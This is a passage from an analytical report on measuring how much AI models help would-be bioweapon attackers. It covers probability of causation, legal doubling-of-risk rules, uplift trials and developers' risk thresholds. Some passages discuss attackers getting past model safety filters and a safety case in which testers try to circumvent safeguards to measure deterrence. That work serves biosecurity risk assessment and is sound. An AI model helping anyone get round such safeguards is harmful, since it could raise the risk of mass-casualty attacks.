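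Carl also belongs to many other groups, defined by traits such as his age, degree subject and practice with chatbots, and each could give a different PN. Using all of this information would shrink the group until it contained only Carl, leaving no control arm to compare him with. Even the PN of 1 in the table's last row depends on only three successes. Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2024), in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, deal with this by defining their quantities for a group with stated characteristics. Someone who wants a figure for an individual can then use the figure for people who share those characteristics. This is sensible as long as whoever quotes the figure also names the group.

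The right figure also depends on who is asking. Dawid and colleagues point out that an onlooker who sees the woman take an aspirin may infer that her headache is bad, and so that she was less likely than most people to recover, with or without the aspirin. She already knows how bad it is and learns nothing new from her decision to take the aspirin, so she and the onlooker can reasonably give different probabilities for the same recovery.

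This matters for Carl because he chose to use the model, whereas the trial assigned it at random. In the previous section's example of people who chose for themselves, PN was 0.4 instead of 0.67, because the people who chose the model were more able than average. Attackers who choose a model may need it more than the average participant, because they are stuck, or less, because they are resourceful and use every tool they can find. Nobody has the data on attackers needed to correct for this.

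### The doubling-of-risk rule

A civil court usually has to decide whether something is more likely than not, so it needs to know only whether PN is above one half. Many American courts have used the risk ratio to decide this. PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, so:

RR > 2 means 1/RR < ½, and therefore PN > ½

If an exposure more than doubles the number of cases in a group, more than half of the group's cases are extra.

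*Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on the legal blog Tortini, quotes *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 case about swine flu vaccine and a rare nerve disorder, in which the court held that a relative risk above 2 was enough to meet the claimant's burden of proof. Another Tortini post quotes the 1994 first edition of a reference manual for federal judges, which also set the threshold at 2. In 2004, according to Zhang, Wang and Miao, a Californian federal court required claimants in litigation over silicone breast implants to show a doubling of the risk. But in 1999 an appeals court rejected a "doubling dose" analysis in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

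The inference from a ratio above 2 does not require monotonicity, because hurting some people can only raise PN. It does depend on other assumptions:

- The ratio measures the effect of the exposure and not a difference between the groups. Random assignment takes care of this in a trial.
- The ratio really is above 2. The invented trial's estimate of 3 is too imprecise to establish a doubling.
- The individual resembles the people in the study, and nothing else known about the case makes causation more or less likely.

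The last assumption is the weakest in Carl's case, for the reasons already given. Dawid and colleagues work through an example in which the overall risk ratio is exactly 2, so PN is at least 0.5. If we also learn one yes-or-no fact about the person, PN is between 0.8 and 1 if the answer is yes, but could be anything from 0 to 1 if it is no.

PN can exceed one half even when the ratio is below 2, because 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound. Suppose that 6% of people succeed with the model and 4% without it, so the ratio is 1.5 and the lower bound on PN is 0.33. If bad advice from the model causes two of the four people in every hundred who would succeed without it to fail, the other two succeed either way, and the model must have helped four more people to produce the six successes. PN is then 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, the same as in the invented trial with a ratio of 3.

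*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, concludes that when the risk ratio is below 2, epidemiological evidence alone does not show whether causation is more likely than not, and has to be weighed with whatever else is known. So a developer with a risk ratio of 1.5 could not use that figure alone to show that its model was probably irrelevant to an attack.

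### Successes that would have come later

A low ratio can also mislead, even if the model hurts nobody, because an exposure may bring forward something that would have happened anyway. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes "excess" cases, which would not have occurred by a given date without the exposure, from "etiologic" cases, in which the exposure played some part. Every excess case is etiologic, but a case that the exposure brings forward from year 15 to year 10 is etiologic without adding to the total at year 20.

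Greenland and Robins give the example of a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, whereas 18 would have done so without the radiation. The radiation may have caused six new cases and had no effect on the other 18, which means it was involved in 25% of the cases. It may instead have been involved in all 24 by making each one occur five years earlier. The excess is six either way, and they note that studying more people would not show which explanation is right.

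An uplift trial with a deadline has the same problem. Suppose that the invented trial lasted eight weeks, and consider two models that would both have produced its results:

| Per 100 people in each arm | Model brings success forward by two weeks | Model adds new successes |
|---|---|---|
| Success by week 8 with the model | 12 | 12 |
| Success by week 8 without it | 4 | 4 |
| Successes by week 8 in which the model played a part | 12 | 8 |
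| Extra successes after a year | 0 | 8 |

In the middle column, eight people in the control arm were within two weeks of success when the trial ended. PN is 0.67 if "failed" means "failed by week 8". If it means "never succeeded", PN is zero even though the model sped up all 12 people, because they would all have succeeded eventually without it.

The choice of definition matters in court. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later or not at all. By that standard, 1 − 1/RR can be far too low as an estimate of the probability of causation. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) says that one of the most common errors expert witnesses make is to treat such a fraction as the probability of causation without qualification. He adds that the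 error also appears in precedents and legislation.

Tortini replies in *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) that epidemiologists can calculate the risk ratio separately for different periods after exposure. This would help in an uplift trial. If researchers kept the invented trial open for two more weeks, the control arm would catch up in one case and not in the other. But two curves of success over time still don't show which people the model sped up, or by how much.

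Counting every hastened case also has a drawback, because it ignores how much sooner each one happened. Greenland and Robins imagine a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The bullet caused his death whether he would otherwise have lived for ten seconds or 70 years. They recommend counting excess cases when all that matters is whether something happens by a set time, and measuring the change in timing when that matters too. Timing probably matters for attacks, since a slower plot gives the police longer to find it and the plotter longer to give up. A trial should therefore report how long people took as well as how many succeeded. The Active Site trial did so for cell culture, where the gain was about six days.

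### If success is partly luck

All of this assumes a definite answer to whether Carl would have failed without the model. Dawid and colleagues ask whether such a claim can be true or false. If success depends partly on chance, even someone who knew everything about Carl could state only his chance of succeeding without the model.

Dawid and Musio describe a "stochastic causal model" for such cases, which compares the actual world with an imagined one in which the person lacks the exposure. Some features, such as Carl's ability, are the same in both worlds, but his luck in the actual world doesn't predict his luck in the imagined one. PN is the chance of failing without the AI model, averaged over the kinds of people who succeed with it.

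In the invented trial, able people have a 40% chance of success without the model and the others have none. Of the 12 who succeed with it, nine are able and three are not:

PN = (9/12) × (1 − 0.4) + (3/12) × (1 − 0) = 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70

If Carl is one of the able people, his own PN is 0.6. If outcomes are fixed, this number reflects an investigator's ignorance about which type of person Carl is, and better evidence could in principle move it to 0 or 1. If outcomes are chancy, better evidence about Carl's ability would make the 0.6 more accurate but would never move it to 0 or 1. In that case, the most informative thing to say about him may be that the model raised his chance of success from 40% to 90%.

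The calculation gives an exact figure where the previous section had a range, but only because it assumes that luck in the two worlds is unrelated. Somebody has to decide which features the two worlds share. A power cut is a shared feature if it would have ruined Carl's work with or without the model, but not if it mattered only because the model had led him to work on a particular night. Dawid and Musio call this choice "a matter of imagination rather than science". Their example is the American states that sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. Had the companies publicised the dangers earlier, people might have lived longer and cost the health services more. The states' claim makes sense only if one imagines people who lived just as long but in better health.

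### What evidence about one case can add

An investigator would have more to go on than a trial. Carl's earlier failures may be the most useful evidence, because they show how he did without the model. Dawid suggests in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) that someone with a headache could use his own past headaches for comparison instead of other people's. Suppose that Carl had failed ten times without the model before he succeeded with it. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, a standard formula puts his chance on another unaided attempt at 1 in 12:

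chance of success = (past successes + 1) ÷ (past attempts + 2) = 1 ÷ 12 ≈ 8%

If luck on one attempt is unrelated to luck on another, PN is about 0.92. But this treats the attempts as interchangeable. People learn from failure, so Carl might have succeeded on the eleventh attempt anyway. Dawid similarly warns that past headaches are a poor guide to today's if today's is unusually severe.

Investigators can see from chat logs what the model contributed. If Carl opened an account and never used it, the model almost certainly made no difference. PN should rise if the model solved a problem that had held him up for months, and fall if it gave him wrong advice that he ignored. These details matter because, as Rubinstein and colleagues explain, once investigators know that an intermediate event occurred, the relevant probability is the one for cases where it occurred, which generally differs from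 the overall probability.

Trial data on intermediate steps can also narrow the range for PN, even when nobody knows whether Carl went through those steps. In a version of the aspirin example, Dawid and colleagues suppose that the drug works entirely through one measurable change in the body. Trial data on that change lower the upper bound on PN from 1 to 0.76 and leave the lower bound at 0.6. An uplift trial could record whether each participant arrived at a correct plan, but a model can also help with troubleshooting, so its effect would not run entirely through the plan. Dawid and colleagues show that when only part of an effect runs through the measured step, the extra data sometimes do not narrow the range at all.

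Knowing how an exposure works can settle a single case when population frequencies can't. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both give a recovery rate of 80%, so trial results could not be used to tell them apart. But everyone who dies after the first treatment would have died without it, while half of those who die after the second would have lived.

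We can't tell from the log what Carl would have done without the chatbot. He may have had a manual with the same answer, or he might have asked another chatbot. PN, like uplift, depends on the comparator. If nobody who would succeed with the alternative would fail with the model, the success rates from the earlier comparison of three control arms give a PN of 0.67 when the alternative is the internet alone, 0.25 when it is the developer's previous model and 0.08 when it is a downloadable rival. Seized devices might show which of these alternatives Carl had, but not whether he would have used them, or how well.

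Finding that Carl needed the manual wouldn't rule out the model as a cause either, because he may have needed both. Dawid and colleagues give the example of a smoker with lung cancer who lived beside a busy road. Smoking and air pollution could each have been necessary, so the probabilities that each was a cause can add up to more than 1. It is safer to speak of "a cause" of Carl's success than of "the cause".

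Investigators also have to judge how strongly each piece of evidence counts. An investigator might start from a PN of 0.67, which is odds of 2 to 1, and judge that logs like Carl's are three times as likely from someone who needed the model as from someone who did not. The odds become 6 to 1, and PN rises to 0.86. To check that factor of three, she would need a collection of past successes sorted into those that needed the model and those that did not, but no such collection can exist for attempts that people make only once.

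## From trial participants to later models and real attackers

An uplift trial measures the effect of certain models on its participants under certain conditions. Judging danger from the result requires applying it to people who would never volunteer for a study, to models that did not exist at the time, and to work done in secret. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats a single study as evidence about "a specific configuration" rather than about the effects of AI in general.

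### Reweighting the subgroups

Suppose that a trial includes novices and biology graduates. Access to the model raises success by 2 percentage points among the novices and by 10 points among the graduates. To carry the result over to another population, researchers multiply each group's effect by its share of that population and add the products:

80% novices, 20% graduates: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points

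50% novices, 50% graduates: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 points

If the trial recruited equal numbers of novices and graduates and published only the overall effect of 6 points, a reader who applied that figure to a population with four novices for every graduate would overestimate the effect by two-thirds, even though only the mix of people differs.

Risk ratios need an extra step. Researchers have to reweight the success rate in each arm and only then divide, as with these invented rates:

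| | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 |
| Graduates | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| 80/20 mix | 4.8% | 8.4% | 3.6 points | 1.75 |
| 50/50 mix | 10.5% | 16.5% | 6 points | 1.57 |

Averaging the two ratios directly for the 80/20 mix would give 2.7 instead of 1.75.

The method works only if the trial included people from every group in the new population, and if people in each group respond to the model as trial participants in the same group did. So the two populations can differ in ways that researchers have measured and adjusted for, but not in any other way that changes the effect.

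Attackers probably don't meet that condition. Suppose one in five novices in the trial was unusually persistent, and the model added 6 points for these people and 1 point for the rest. The average for novices is still 2 points. But if every novice attacker is that persistent, the true effect in the 80/20 mix is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 points, almost twice the reweighted estimate. Researchers could measure persistence in their volunteers, but they would still have to guess how common it is among attackers.

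### How the effect varies with expertise

Reweighting also requires separate effect estimates for people at different skill levels, and there is little evidence on these. Hong and colleagues detected no difference in the effect of models on cell culture by participants' reasoning ability (p = 0.90), biology experience (p = 0.27) or experience with language models (p = 0.12).

Those tests could have missed large differences. If the researchers had split the 153 participants into equal halves, the difference between the halves' effects would have had a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. Participants' biology experience also fell in a narrow range, with 84% scoring 10 or less on a 30-point scale. The trial therefore gives no estimate of the effect that could be applied to trained laboratory scientists.

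OpenAI's 2024 trial included both students and experts. The experts gained more from GPT-4, but they also used a version that refused less. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Scientists from neighbouring fields could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. It is plausible that people with intermediate expertise gain the most, but no trial has measured this.

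According to the same review, organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they get more practical use from information than a person working alone. States may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but a small improvement in a state's capabilities could matter more. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report uplift separately for each kind of attacker.

### Experts first, or novices in greater numbers?

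Some commentators argue that trials of novices measure the wrong thing, because experts benefit first when a model improves. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. By the time novices succeed, experts may have had dangerous help for years, so a safety threshold based on novices would be crossed too late. Past attacks give this argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior biodefence researcher was probably behind the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

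The usual reply is that there are far more novices. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, the United States would have about 300 such people among its 300 million inhabitants but only 0.2 among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. A model that raised each expert's chance of success by 10 percentage points would then add as many successes as one that raised each novice's chance by about 0.007 points.

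The reply assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to cause harm and that every successful attack does the same damage, but an expert's attack might well be worse. The reply also answers only part of the argument, because AI could help experts before it helps novices. Trials of experts would be useful as an early warning even if novices eventually accounted for most of the added risk. Uplift trials don't measure how many people in either group would attempt an attack, so that has to be estimated separately.

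### What a trial of experts would need

No published trial appears to have measured how much models help experienced biologists with physical laboratory work. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run than the Active Site trial. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight because its results could be dangerous.

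Experts also differ from one another more than novices do, which makes a small two-arm trial even less precise. Researchers could reduce this problem with a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with the model and a similar one without it, in random order. If r is the correlation between a person's two scores:

people needed in a crossover ÷ people needed in a two-arm trial = (1 − r) ÷ 2

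If experts' scores with and without AI had a correlation of 0.6, testing 20 experts both ways would give as precise an estimate as dividing 100 people between two arms. This depends on the two tasks being well matched and, as in any repeated test of the same person, on little learning carrying over from the first task to the second.

Finding experts who will work without AI may be the bigger obstacle. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem among software developers. An earlier METR study had found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower. METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, but a growing number of developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably gained the most from AI, so the experiment likely underestimated its benefit. A cut in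 pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who took part.

Biologists might respond the same way. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers already use AI heavily, although it helps them less in the laboratory.

One way to get around refusals is to give every participant a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Both groups had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The result comes from a single harmless task and, like the Beam trial's, compares two models rather than work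 with and without AI.

### Models that change faster than trials

Trial results can't be reweighted to estimate the effect of a later model, just as they can't be reweighted to represent a group of people missing from the trial, because no past participant has used that model. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The trial's results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last laboratory session. Developers, however, usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

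METR proposes running thorough trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check each model released in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks could still be trusted. If each trial cost $1.9 million, as the Active Site trial did, two a year would cost $3.8 million, and AI companies or government institutes could share the expense. METR thinks skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a study, are scarcer than money.

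This is the most practical of the proposals, but its evidence would still be old. If each trial took six months to publish, the latest published result would always describe models that participants had used between six and twelve months earlier. METR also points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use one more model is easy, but measuring that model's own effect is harder because it requires a separate arm. With 75 people per arm, a trial of three models and a control group would need 300 participants.

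The plan also depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds a danger after release, the developer of a hosted model can tighten its safeguards, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. METR accepts this limit and urges developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters take months to develop.

For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, METR suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting as new models appear. This would avoid the delay of setting up a new study each time. Researchers would have to compare each model's users with controls who joined at the same time, because recruits in March may differ from recruits in September. That leaves few people for each comparison. If ten people joined each arm every month and a model stayed current for two months, there would be 20 per arm, but detecting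 even a rise from 5% to 25% with 80% power requires about 46 per arm. An eight-week task would also take up nearly all of those two months. A continuous trial is therefore better suited to showing a trend over many models than to clearing any one of them.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a faster method, which is to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Researchers would fit an equation to past trials:

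predicted uplift ratio = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Each β is how much the predicted ratio rises for one extra point on that benchmark. A developer could enter a new model's scores and predict its uplift on the day training finished. It could then run trials with people as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift exceeded a set level.

There are far too few past trials to fit such an equation. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations, but only five have a published ratio. Some of those five tested several models, so there are nine ratios in total, across four tasks. No task has ratios for more than three models.

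For one of these tasks, a written exercise on reconstructing a virus, the ratios are 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose these models scored 20, 30 and 40 on a benchmark (the scores are invented). A straight line fitted to the three points accounts for 91% of the variation and predicts a ratio of about 2.7 for a new model that scores 60. But with only three points, the 95% prediction interval runs from zero to about 7, so the new model might make people much worse at the task or multiply their scores sevenfold. The calculation also treats the three ratios as exact, although each comes from a small trial.

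Adding more benchmarks would not help much. With two benchmarks and a constant term, the equation could fit three ratios perfectly whether or not the benchmarks had anything to do with uplift. Scores also tend to rise and fall together, and when they do, we cannot tell from the data which of them matters for uplift. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of how well models adapt laboratory procedures in nine areas of biology, the models differed in their overall level but not in which areas they were good at.

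The most dangerous error in this scheme is a prediction that is too low, because researchers would then never run the trial that could correct it. The equation might still help them choose which model to test next, but it cannot yet justify leaving a model untested.

### Benchmarks, protocols and laboratory results

Several groups worked in 2026 on making benchmarks more like real laboratory work. The 149 tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* come from changes that scientists made to published procedures during their own experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. *LABBench2* is a harder successor to LAB-Bench, and models scored 26% to 46% lower on it than on the original, depending on the type of task. The drop came from the harder questions, so it is hard to tell from a score how dangerous a model is unless researchers have linked that test to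 what people can do.

Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) introduces a review of how far such measurements are from estimating real-world risk. Turner is also planning a trial on the question, funded by a $3.4 million grant awarded in September 2026. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, the team will recruit about 150 senior undergraduates and first-year graduate students in biology and related fields, and randomly assign them to write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols with either a leading AI model or web search alone. Staff at the company Signature Science, who won't know which group wrote each protocol, will score it and then try to carry it out with harmless organisms and standard cells.

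This design could show whether high-scoring protocols are more likely to work, which no trial of written plans has established. Because professionals will do the laboratory work, it could also separate planning from hands-on skill, but it will not show whether the students could have carried out their own protocols.

No published study appears to have repeated the eight-week Active Site trial with 2026 models, although Rodriguez and colleagues found that these models no longer make several mistakes that earlier models made. After the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw the 2025 results, its median forecast was that 7% of participants with model access would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. The panel had greatly overestimated the 2025 models and may since have overcorrected. The institute notes that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters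 expected.

### Do trial conditions understate or overstate the help?

Even with the right people and a current model, a trial's conditions differ from an attacker's. The Active Site trial differed in both directions:

| In the trial | For an attacker | Likely error in the estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours of training in using models | Possibly months of practice | Too low |
| General-purpose chatbots | Possibly specialised tools built on a model | Too low |
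| Eight weeks, with no work outside the sessions | No fixed deadline | Unclear, since more time helps people without the model too |
| Equipment and supplies provided | Has to obtain them | Difference too high, ratio unclear |
| Safety filters switched off | May face refusals | Too high |
| No reason to hide | Fears discovery | Probably too high |

Tools may be the most important reason a trial could understate how much AI helps attackers. Hong and colleagues mention newer AI systems specialised in biology that make fewer errors when analysing DNA sequences, the kind of work where the trial's chatbots often failed. Chan and colleagues describe a system of several language-model agents that helped junior researchers complete gene-editing experiments, and other systems that directed laboratory robots. A robot could do some of the manual work that novices found hard, though an attacker would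 need access to one.

A trial that provides supplies can overstate the difference in success rates between its arms, and can understate the ratio if the model also helps people obtain supplies. Suppose that only 30% of people in either arm of the invented trial could have obtained what they needed, regardless of their laboratory skill. The success rates would fall from 12% to 3.6% with the model and from 4% to 1.2% without it. The difference would shrink from 8 points to 2.4, but the ratio would still be 3. If the model also helped people obtain supplies, so that 50% of its users could get them, the rates would be 6% and 1.2%. The difference would then be 4.8 points, still less than the trial's 8, but the ratio would rise to 5.

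With safety filters on, the effect depends on how many people get past them. If a quarter do, and the rest perform as well as the control arm, an 8-point effect falls to 2 points. Fear of discovery could reduce the effect further, because someone who suspects a company is reading the conversation may ask vaguer questions or use a weaker model on a private computer. But the same fear would also stop people from asking human experts for help, which could make a private chatbot more valuable.

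METR says nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. Researchers could test some of these conditions by randomising them too, for example by giving half the model arm a month of practice or leaving the filters on for half, but they can't ethically reproduce an attacker's motives or fear of arrest.

Only expert judgement is available for those parts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of a future trial's participants completed the core tasks, and 1.3% if 50% did. A tenfold rise in the completion rate raised the forecast only about fourfold. One possible reason is that the institute's definition of "human-caused" includes accidental leaks, which have little to do with what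 novices can learn from a chatbot.

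## Which quantity a risk threshold should use

A trial result can trigger action only if a developer or government has decided how much uplift is too much. The leading developers have published thresholds, but most describe that level in words without giving a number, and these descriptions imply different quantities.

### What the developers' thresholds measure

OpenAI's current threshold for biology and chemistry dates from April 2025, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes it in full. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful counterfactual assistance that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". That assistance is measured against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with new laws in California and the EU, uses almost the same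 wording for the second of three tiers.

This threshold implies a difference between how many novices could create such a threat with the model and how many could with the tools of 2021. OpenAI doesn't say how large a difference would be "meaningful". Keeping the baseline fixed at 2021 avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which each model adds little risk over the last one while the total keeps growing. A control arm that has internet access but no AI features comes close to this baseline.

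The top tier is defined by an absolute level of ability, with no comparator. A model belongs there if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

The same document's definition of the risks it covers includes those where a model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. It is also closer to the question about Carl, because it concerns the model's part in one event.

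These thresholds may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but on 18 August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This implies uplift, but the threshold doesn't specify how much or compared with what.

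The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise (for example, with only the best AI models of 2023) require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Such a team succeeds with the model and fails without it, so it is the "helped" type in the earlier table of potential outcomes. Anthropic doesn't say how many teams would have to be of that type.

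Anthropic's previous policy committed it to bringing the absolute risk from its models down to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The February version, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite, drops that unilateral commitment. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models and on whether the benefits justify it. It revised the novel-weapons threshold in May.

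Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to naming expected harm. In its September 2025 version, the first threshold for these weapons was uplift to people with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm at a severe scale. This threshold is a difference in expected harm, and a trial measures a difference in success rates, so a trial can supply only part of it.

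Amazon has gone furthest in setting numerical criteria. Gupta and colleagues find three requirements in the developers' frameworks: the users are non-experts, the model enables them to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and its expert-level instruction gives them material uplift. They test for material uplift with the difference rule described earlier, and for reliability with the plans' estimated likelihood of success, which is an absolute level. A model must meet all the criteria to fit their full definition, so the definition combines a difference with a level.

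None of these thresholds is a ratio, although Vaccaro and colleagues recommend ratios and Anthropic has reported them for its trials of written plans.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Almost all of these are capability thresholds, because they describe what a model can do or help someone do. A risk threshold would set a limit on added likelihood or expected harm, such as one extra chance in 1,000 per year of an epidemic. The names can mislead, since the "risk tiers" in OpenAI's 2026 document describe abilities.

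The main argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test a model's abilities before release but cannot observe how many people want to cause an epidemic or how many of them the police would stop. Honest estimates of those numbers can differ a hundredfold, and a developer under commercial pressure could choose the lower one. Outsiders can also check a capability result later, because changes in the world don't alter it.

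A capability matters only because of the harm it might lead to. The same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one behind good filters, and a capability threshold by itself does not account for that difference. It also provides no way to compare a moderate gain in biology with a large gain in cyberattacks, or to decide whether a safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

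Most developers therefore use capability to trigger a review and risk to decide what happens next. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI looks for capability levels that would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised that risk. Anthropic similarly recommends that a developer whose model reaches the lower threshold make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", which is a risk criterion without a numerical limit.

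Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer might supply one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In theirs, testers try to get round the safeguards and record how much effort it takes. The developer enters that measurement into an "uplift model", which estimates how many would-be attackers the effort would deter and how much risk remains. The estimated risk rises as testers find quicker ways round the safeguards, so the developer can track it after release. The earlier calculation, in which an 8-point effect shrinks to 2, assumed that a quarter of people would get past the filters. The uplift model bases its estimate on test results instead, but it still depends on guesses about how many attackers there are and how hard they would try.

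### Two models that rank differently

The choice of quantity can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that trials of two invented models, each on its own task, gave these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the model | 0.1% | 40% |
| Success with the model | 0.3% | 60% |
| Risk ratio | 3 | 1.5 |
| Minimum probability of necessity (PN) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Risk difference | 0.2 points | 20 points |
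| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 2 | 200 |

Model B adds a hundred times as many successes per person who tries as model A does, although A looks worse by ratio and by minimum PN. If a regulator could restrict only one of them, and expected the same number of attempts and the same damage per success with either model, it should restrict B.

The reason is that harm depends on the number of extra successes:

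added expected harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success

The ratio doesn't appear in this formula, and neither does PN. PN concerns a success that has already happened, which is what a court deciding who was to blame would care about. But a thousand attempts with A produce only three successes in which the question could arise, while a thousand with B produce 600:

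A: 0.67 × 3 = 2 extra successes

B: 0.33 × 600 = 200 extra successes

So a threshold based on PN alone would be strictest about models that are often necessary for success, even if success is very rare. Unlike PN, the difference also needs no monotonicity assumption. If the model makes some people fail, those failures reduce the harm, and the difference already counts them.

The risk difference isn't enough by itself either, because expected damage also depends on the number of attempts and the damage per success. With equal numbers of attempts, A would be the more dangerous model if a success at its task did more than a hundred times as much damage as a success at B's. With five attempts a year and $100 billion of damage per success, A adds 5 × 0.002 × $100 billion, or $1 billion of expected damage a year. With 100 attempts a year and $1 million per success, B adds 100 × 0.2 × $1 million,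 or $20 million.

The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, but more people might try if they had access to a model. Suppose that ten people a year would attempt A's task without the model and 20 would with it. Expected successes would rise from 0.01 to 0.06 a year, an increase of 0.05, but the formula with ten attempts gives only 0.02. A trial can't detect the change in attempts, because the researchers decide how many people make one.

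### The case for ratios

Ratios are useful for a different step, applying a trial's result to the real world. Real attackers face obstacles that trials leave out, so their success rate without the model is probably far below a control arm's. Suppose it is 0.01%. Adding the 8 points from the earlier invented trial gives 8.01%, an implausible 800-fold increase. Multiplying by that trial's ratio of 3 gives 0.03%, which is at least plausible.

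If the missing obstacles stop the same share of people with and without the model, the ratio stays at 3 and the difference shrinks, as in the example where only 30% of people could obtain supplies. The ratio can then go straight into an estimate of harm:

added expected harm = harm expected without the model × (risk ratio − 1)

This is convenient where history provides a baseline, such as the number of attacks of some kind in the past 50 years.

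But a ratio may change when the real task is harder than the trial's. In the earlier example of plan scores, the same improvement doubled the chance of success with a low pass mark and multiplied it by about 700 with a high one. A ratio from an easy proxy task can therefore be much too low for a hard real task. The ratio would be too high if the model helped only with steps that attackers could do anyway.

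Ratios also make poor triggers because they have a ceiling. If 40% of people succeed without a model, the ratio can't exceed 2.5 even if everyone succeeds with it. A rule that required action at a ratio of 3 could never apply to model B's task.

It is sensible to use whichever scale carries over better from the trial to the real world, then convert the result into extra successes before making a decision. Either way, someone has to estimate the real-world baseline.

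### From a ten-point rise to an annual probability

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) attempts the whole conversion for one narrow danger, that of an individual or very small group making a virus and starting an epidemic. Righetti, who later co-wrote the Active Site trial, wrote the report for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It describes what would happen if AI passed two tests. First, in a trial, AI access would have to add 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus of a certain complexity. Second, AI would have to help people write attack plans that an expert panel rated "satisfactory", which no plan in RAND's 2024 trial was.

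If a model passed both tests and nobody added safeguards, Righetti estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The main inputs are these:

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
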